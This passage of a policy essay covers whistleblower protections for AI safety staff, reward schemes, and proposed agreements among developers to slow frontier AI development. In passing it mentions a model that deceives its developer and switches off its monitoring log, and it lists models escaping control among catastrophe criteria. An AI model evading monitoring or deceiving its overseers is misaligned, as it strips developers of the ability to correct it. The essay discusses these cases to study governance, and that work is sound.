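| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
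| Remedies | Damages, court orders, legal fees, fine of up to $10,000 | The same | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Set by each country; employer must justify the dismissal | Right to sue; no forced arbitration |
| Can a contract waive the right? | Employer may not make rules against reporting | Employer may not make contracts against reporting | No express ban on waivers | No | No |

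The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the most comprehensive of the laws written for AI. In force since January 2026, it gives large developers new legal duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's story might therefore win today, on the grounds of having reported the company's statements about the model rather than the model itself.

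When a reported danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophes.

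The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The model in Bullock and Arnold's story would probably not qualify, since the damage is too small and a person directs the attacks. Nor would a chatbot whose bad advice killed hundreds of people in separate incidents. The institute notes that New York's general law covers serious danger to even one person.

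Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this change along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late changes for narrowing who is eligible. Developers often hire contractors to look for faults in their models by attacking them, so the law leaves some of the people most likely to find a danger unprotected if they report it. It does not protect outside evaluators either.

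Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law. The institute adds that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made a report.

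SB 53 is stronger on proof. The employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A vague statement about a breach of trust would not be enough. A judge deciding whether to block a dismissal while the case continues must also consider the chilling effect on colleagues.

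There seems to be no public example of anyone using SB 53 to report a danger in 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year, starting in 2027.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, invited anyone with relevant information to contact his office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He said that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents. The suit relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. If a court agrees, reckless testing will be unlawful in California, and the general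 whistleblower law will protect any employee who reports it, even one who doesn't expect it to cause 50 casualties.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. An early version included protections for staff, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has sections on transparency, reporting and penalties but none on whistleblowers, though it leaves rights under other laws intact.

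That matters less than it might, because New York's general law is already broader than SB 53. It forbids employers to retaliate against someone who discloses a practice that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. An employee must normally try to notify her employer before going to a public body, according to Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025), though there are exceptions, including for imminent danger. The law's main drawback is that most of the leading American developers' safety staff work in California.

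In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) notes that her alert named no company. Her office can already act on poor data security and hacking. From January it can also seek up to $1 million for a first breach of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones.

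The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, when the European Commission also gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. In November 2025, the Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people who work with these developers report breaches anonymously. The directive is the only one of these laws that sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. It also protects whistleblowers' relatives who could face retaliation at work. The institute thinks this protection would be useful around San Francisco, where spouses often both work in AI. But each member state enforces the directive through its own law, so it probably does little for a tester whose job is in California.

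The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover staff across the United States. Its danger standard is close to New York's, and courts have not read the same words in federal law as requiring a catastrophe, according to Sayidali and colleagues. It would also let people report security weaknesses that could allow a foreign power to steal a model. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill would give people six years to file a claim. In June, Senator Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. It was still pending on November 5, 2026.

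Congress could also take protection away. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, though it includes its own whistleblower protections. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* adds that states could keep laws of "general applicability", so the general whistleblower laws of California and New York should survive. SB 53's transparency duties look much more likely to be overridden. If they were, employees could no longer report breaches of them. The effect on employees would then depend largely on how well the federal protections replaced what they had lost.

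Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 White House executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but an employee deciding whether to rely on SB 53 now has to consider that the law may no longer be in force when her case comes to court.

### A test that was too short

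Suppose Ana's company releases a new model after five days of testing, and she thinks it needed six weeks. She has found nothing wrong with the model, and the company has broken no rule. Could she safely tell a government official about her concern?

**California's general law** would not protect her, because she has no breach of law to report.

**SB 53** probably wouldn't protect her either. As a tester she is almost certainly a covered employee, but she needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific danger of catastrophe, and she can say only that nobody has checked properly for one.

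New York's law would give her a better chance because the danger need not be catastrophic. The danger must still be specific, so she would have to persuade a court that releasing such a powerful model almost untested is a specific danger in itself.

The EU's whistleblower directive might help Ana, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, and a five-day evaluation might not meet that standard. The directive would protect her if she had reasonable grounds to think the company had fallen short, even if she turned out to be wrong, but not if she accepted that it had complied.

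The federal bill would leave her in much the same position as New York's law. Bullock and Arnold expect it would not cover fears of highly speculative harms.

So none of the five laws clearly protects her. The problem is broader than any one threshold, because a law that requires a specific danger requires her to know what a proper test would have found. If competition shortens testing, it creates more of the worries that these laws handle worst.

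She would be in a much stronger position if her company's published framework had promised six weeks of testing. Releasing the model after five days would then breach SB 53, and any employee in California could report it. A precise promise therefore gives staff both legal protection and an argument to use with their managers, and a company that makes its framework vaguer reduces both. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which turned firm commitments into goals, probably had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

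The log that switches itself off would also be easier to report than a short test. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If Ana saw the model do this during ordinary work and the company failed to report it within 15 days, she could report the failure.

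Legal protection depends as much on whom an employee tells as on what she tells them. None of the American laws in the table protects talking to a journalist or an outside safety researcher, the kind of contact that preceded the dismissals at OpenAI.

### Paying people to report

A reward could leave an employee better off for speaking up, while legal protection at best leaves her where she was before. The best-known reward scheme is run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. If someone's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. If it collected $20 million, the reward would be between $2 million and $6 million.

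By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold, or about $5 million each on average. Most people who send a tip get nothing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, though the awards mostly relate to tips from earlier years.

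Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI. They would give whistleblowers a higher percentage of the penalty, unless it is very large, because AI staff may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. But reporting conduct that carries no penalty would still earn nothing. Rewards therefore have the same gap as ordinary whistleblower law. Ana would get no reward for reporting a test that was legal but too short, however high the percentage.

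Even where the rules carry penalties, a share of the penalty may be too small to make up for what an employee could lose by speaking out. California can collect at most $1 million for one breach of SB 53's transparency rules. A 30 percent reward would be $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A 10 percent reward would be $150 million, but the EU pays no rewards.

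Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal bill offers a reward. A separate California bill, introduced in February 2026, would pay 15 to 33 percent for tips about breaches of privacy law, according to National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026). The SEC's existing reward scheme may be more useful to AI staff, because a developer that sells shares can commit a securities offence by misleading investors about safety. An Anthropic employee who knew the company had done this could report it and might receive an award.

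### Thirty people who reported

Beri and Baker studied what motivates whistleblowers and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and recorded 58 facts. They left blank anything they couldn't establish, so many of their results are ranges. For example, "57 to 67 percent" means 17 of the 30 people for certain, and 20 if every unclear case counts.

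| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last one to somebody outside it. This is consistent with people reporting internally, getting no result and then going outside. Two of the four who sought anonymity later lost it.

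The sample has a serious bias, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, because everyone in it reported successfully and became well known. People who stay anonymous rarely become well known, so the share of all whistleblowers who report anonymously is surely higher than 13 percent. The retaliation figure may be too high, since a company that punishes an employee is more likely to make the news than one that quietly fixes the problem. Above all, the sample includes nobody who kept silent, so it can't show what would have persuaded such people to speak up.

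Legislators can't conclude from the figures on motive that money matters little, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. People with strong moral motives are also the most likely to speak without a reward, so a scheme that pays would be aimed at everybody else.

### Leaks, false reports and cost

Companies' most serious objection to such laws is that they help secrets reach rivals. The American laws reduce this risk by protecting only reports made to officials or people inside the company. SB 53 also requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing a report to other parts of government. Some risk remains because officials can leak too. But an employee could sell a training method to a competitor without a whistleblower law, and none of these laws would protect her if she did.

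Some people will report in bad faith, particularly if reports are rewarded. At least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge, but they had also exposed real wrongdoing, so a grudge is a poor reason to dismiss a report. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed. If officials often punished innocent companies, firms would expect a fine whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. The requirement that whistleblowers reasonably believe their claims filters out some bad reports before they reach an investigator.

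Rewards can also give honest employees a reason to delay their reports. If the reward is a percentage, an employee gains when the offence grows before she reports it, which would be a bad incentive for people who watch for disasters. Paying people may also weaken the moral motive that most whistleblowers seem to have, though Beri and Baker cite experiments with conflicting results on this.

The objection about cost is strongest when applied to the government. Critics of the SEC's scheme say that 30 to 50 people have to sift its tens of thousands of tips, or more than 600 each a year if there are 40 people. An AI office would receive far fewer, since only a few thousand people are in a position to see the most serious risks, but it would need staff who could understand a report about a model's hidden reasoning, and developers pay such people extremely well. The direct cost to companies is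 small. Bullock and Arnold note that the federal bill only requires them not to retaliate. Indirectly, it may make managers hesitate to dismiss a poorly performing employee who has complained, especially where the company carries the burden of proof.

### Whether the law makes speaking worthwhile

Protection from retaliation lowers the expected personal loss from speaking, C in the rule given earlier. In the example with a close rival, Ana valued speaking at 6 and her expected loss at 20. A law that halved her risk of dismissal would reduce the loss to 10, and she would still keep quiet. She would speak only if the law cut the risk by more than 70%.

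A reward looks like a way around this, but it pays only if the report succeeds. If R is the value of the reward to her, Ana speaks when

p × (H + R) > C.

With a 15 percent chance of success, harm averted of 40 and an expected loss of 20, the reward R would have to be more than 93, which is nearly the 100 that her whole job is worth to her. If her risk of dismissal were halved, a reward of 27 would be enough. But if she put her chance of success at only 1 percent, she would need a reward worth almost ten times her job even with that protection, because she would think she was very unlikely to receive it.

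Doubt that anyone will act on a concern needs a different remedy from fear of retaliation. In at least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had this doubt, almost as many as had feared retaliation. The AI staff who answered AIWI's survey also doubted that the government would act.

They have a point about the present law. The institute observes that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change course. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Ben's committee heard his concerns and launched anyway. He could take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general with full protection, but the attorney general might only be able to pass it on.

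The law does more against non-disclosure. If an employee reveals that a company hid an incident it had a duty to report, officials can punish the company. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors may also raise an employee's chance of success inside the company, because managers can no longer keep every anonymous warning from the board. Bonta's lawsuit may persuade some staff that an official will act, although he brought it after an attack.

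A regulator with real powers could also examine the rival, which no manager can do. Ana discounted the harm from 100 to 40 because she thought a competitor would probably release a model with the same fault. If she reported the fault to an official who could order both companies to fix it, she would no longer need to discount the harm, and speaking would be worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her. With her risk of dismissal also halved, she would speak.

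## Agreements to slow down together

Hotlines, evaluators and whistleblower laws protect the person who warns. An agreement between rivals to slow down would reduce the harm a warning does to the company, because no developer falls behind when all of them delay. In the earlier example, a close rival cut the value Ana put on speaking from 30 to 6 and doubled her expected loss to 20. If the failed test delayed the rival too, her figures would return roughly to what they were without a rival, and she would report the log.

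A shared delay still costs money. Anthropic would have to pay for the computing it has committed to buy, even if OpenAI was waiting too. Managers would therefore have some reason to resist a safety warning, though less than if their company were delaying alone.

### What the developers proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported.

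Dario Amodei's September essay turned the idea into a plan. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
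2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

The second step is the one that would make warnings easier to raise. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example: if a model could exploit software flaws by itself more than a certain share of the time, its developer would have to pass agreed alignment checks before going further. Amodei also suggested limits on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI.

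Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the essay. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin. OpenAI had already paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks.

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei asked Congress to act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, and suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would give testers far more time than they often get now. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

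### A limit that everyone can measure

Companies that agree on a limit need a way to measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. A lower score is better. Raising e to the power of the score gives the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives these scores on the company's own code:

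| Log-perplexity | Equivalent number of options | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can name yet |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will pass until they reach a safety milestone, such as finding a method to replace reading a model's chain of thought. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

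A bigger problem is that the score covers only the first stage of training. OpenAI concedes that teaching a model to reason makes it much more capable without improving its score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. So a company could respect the limit and keep racing in the later stages.

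A numerical limit would still help staff. If the companies agreed on 0.70 and an engineer saw a model score 0.67, she would only have to report the number, not persuade anyone that the model was dangerous.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Musk for xAI. The others were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and others attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company committed to:

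- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. It sets no penalties, so a company that broke the accord would risk only its reputation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the text names no common auditor or standard testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the four commitments might later become law.

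The board committee could let a tester's finding reach the board through fewer people. But the four commitments don't limit how fast a company may develop AI, and they don't protect employees who report a problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside evaluators, though both had already promised this before signing the accord. Altman has used the accord to argue for common limits. In a post that thezvi quotes, he wrote that discussing perplexity could help the companies keep their promise to set standards together.

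### When two firms slow down and when they race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines whether firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them. In its model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

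A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose both firms have reached the highest capability that is safe, and that capability can grow at speed 1 while safety research advances at a slower speed g. A firm that slows to g alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both firms slow to g, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss.

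The outcome depends on how these two costs compare with the danger of racing. The paper expresses that danger as λ, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce a racing firm's profits as much as the actual danger does.

| Danger of racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, because slowing down doesn't pay even if both do it |
| λ between the two costs | They may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other |
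| λ above (1 − g)α | They can slow down together, and a permanent race can't last, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival doesn't |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so a firm loses 0.5 by slowing down if its rival does too, and 1 if its rival doesn't. The danger is 0.9, between those two values. On the paper's scale of future profits, two equal firms get 0.400 each if both slow down and 0.345 each if both race. But a slightly stronger firm that slows down while its rival races gets only 0.340. Both firms would therefore prefer to slow down together, but neither will slow down alone.

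These results assume that each firm can see how capable the other's AI is. In practice, a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so a firm that cheats can race unnoticed during that time. If g is ½, four months of hidden racing produces a lead equal to two months of full-speed work.

If the danger stays at 0.9 however far the firms go, then by the paper's formulas cheating is worth 0.345 when the rival notices at once and 0.417 when the rival never notices. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.400, so the agreement holds only if the rival would find out soon enough. When the danger is above the higher cost, the firms can keep to a joint slowdown no matter how long their models stay hidden.

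### Where the pressure to race comes from

As described earlier, Gan's overall result is that three racing companies would take 18 months to get through a dangerous stretch of development, and a shared limit would extend this to 69 months. Gan also splits the pressure to race into parts by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. This reduction is measured in hundredths of cumulative hazard, each close to one percentage point of probability when risks are small.

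Under a common rule, a month's delay only postpones everyone's earnings, so the companies accept it for a reduction of 0.25. When three companies race, two more considerations come in:

- Each company counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. It therefore demands three times the reduction, or 0.75.
- A month's delay also shifts the odds of winning by about 7.5 percent towards each rival. There are two rivals, and the prize is half of what is at stake, which adds 7.5 × 2 × ½ = 7.5.

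A racing company therefore demands 8.25, which is 33 times as much as under a common rule. Gan's main example shows what follows:

| Who slows down | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One company of three | 0.06% (its rivals 35%) | 69 (its rivals about 20) | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
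| All three, with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 6 percent falls to 4 if the companies also raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power.

The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest to be first depends on the order in which factors are removed from the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule, while removing it second closes 39 percent. The average is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe in a full race is 25 percent instead of 75. These figures describe Gan's scenario, not the real industry.

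Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company remains free to choose its speed and still demands 8.25 before it will wait another month. The accord's audits could reduce the danger by making companies do more safety research. If all three companies raised safety research to 25 percent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. They would undo some of the benefit by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75 percent into capability.

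### Who would notice a secret training run

In Gan's model, a voluntary limit doesn't last, because each company gains by speeding up again. Somebody has to be able to catch a company that breaks the limit. Embedded evaluators can help, but OpenAI has given METR access to only one large training run, so METR could miss a second one. Employees are much more likely to know about a second run.

Suppose 40 people know that their company is secretly breaking the agreement, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 33 percent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of exposure would rise to 87 percent. The gain would be smaller if the 40 shared the same loyalty or fear, since they would then tend to keep quiet together. Exposure would also be less likely if AI agents did most of the work and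 fewer people knew. With only five people, the chance would be 23 percent, even with the protection.

Protecting staff who speak up at one company also reassures staff at its rivals. An engineer at Anthropic has less reason to believe that OpenAI is cheating if someone at OpenAI could safely report it. Reliable reporting at the rival would also give Ana and her managers better information than a guess about what it will release.

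An agreement would in turn make concerns easier to report. If a large developer wrote the agreed limit into its published safety framework, breaking it would breach SB 53, and California law would protect any employee who told the attorney general. Anthropic's draft federal law also combines the two remedies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would protect whistleblowers and require registered evaluators to tell the Department of Commerce about certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

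However, a false report of a breach could end the slowdown if real companies behaved like the firms in one version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Those firms keep to the agreement because any breach sets off a permanent race. Reports should therefore go first to someone who can check them, not straight to the rival.

### Whether rivals may agree to wait

Companies fear that such an agreement would be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the companies' reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are usually among these, and Felstead explains that a pact to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one.

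Courts may not accept safety as a defense for an agreement to slow down. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because an AI catastrophe would threaten many people who never bought the product. But a company that lost an antitrust suit could owe three times the damage it caused, and states can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

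The law applies only to agreements, so a company can pause alone without breaking it. Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work on it and tells its rivals, who then stop work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop. It is greater if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and greatest if they all sign a formal pact. The commitments and penalties that would make companies keep to a pact are also the strongest evidence that one exists.

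Competition officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the Justice Department's Stanley Woodward offered to meet any developer with a concern, and that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety.

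Officials and companies seem partly to be discussing different things. Woodward referred to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. As Mondaq notes, the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A company can probably tell a competitor about a dangerous flaw legally, but agreeing with that competitor to wait may be illegal. General federal guidelines might have helped, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

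*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Some senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026). Amodei wants a narrow waiver, but PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

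Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop at set thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also bind companies that refuse to join an agreement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many voters said AI had influenced their choice. However, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

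### Developers who don't join

An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leadership dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". If both governments keep these positions, Amodei's third step is a long way off.

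The American companies could still slow down and give up some of their lead. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by about four months. In Gan's scenario, a shared delay of that length lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent, while a delay of a year lowers it to 47 percent. A slowdown might last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, since they would then slow down too. If they don't, anyone who insists on staying ahead could accept a delay of roughly four months at most.

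### Who gains from a slower race

Critics also suspect the leaders of trying to protect their position. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that racing is dangerous, but he points out that Amodei's company is winning and objects to letting the industry police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to follow the rules he wants.

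Anthropic's proposals partly address the complaint about cost. They would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion, so a small start-up would be exempt until it grew.

How an agreement to slow down affects the leading companies depends on what it limits. If every company has to develop at the same speed, the leader stays ahead while the agreement lasts. Under a cap on capability, the leader stops at the cap and the others catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader loses its lead because it pauses or slows while its rival catches up. A fixed ceiling such as the one Pachocki proposes is therefore harder to dismiss as a way of protecting the leaders, though it could still keep newcomers from overtaking them.

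### Slowing down without an agreement

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Amodei and Altman to act without waiting for the federal government. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that their companies "are the frontier", so they could set its pace whenever they liked. He added that they already had good commercial reasons to do so, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits.

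But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it", which is the kind of agreement their lawyers fear. A company that slows down alone achieves much less. In Gan's example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. An 18-point reduction is still large, so an executive who takes the danger seriously can't call slowing down alone pointless.

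*Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports Sacks more strongly if the danger is great enough, because a leader then benefits from slowing down for a while whatever its rival does. Executives who say that the danger is extreme but that they can't slow down first must therefore believe that a catastrophe would hurt their own company less than losing the lead would, or that the paper's model leaves out something important. OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown that they can wait a little. OpenAI paused training Astra for just over two weeks, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks.
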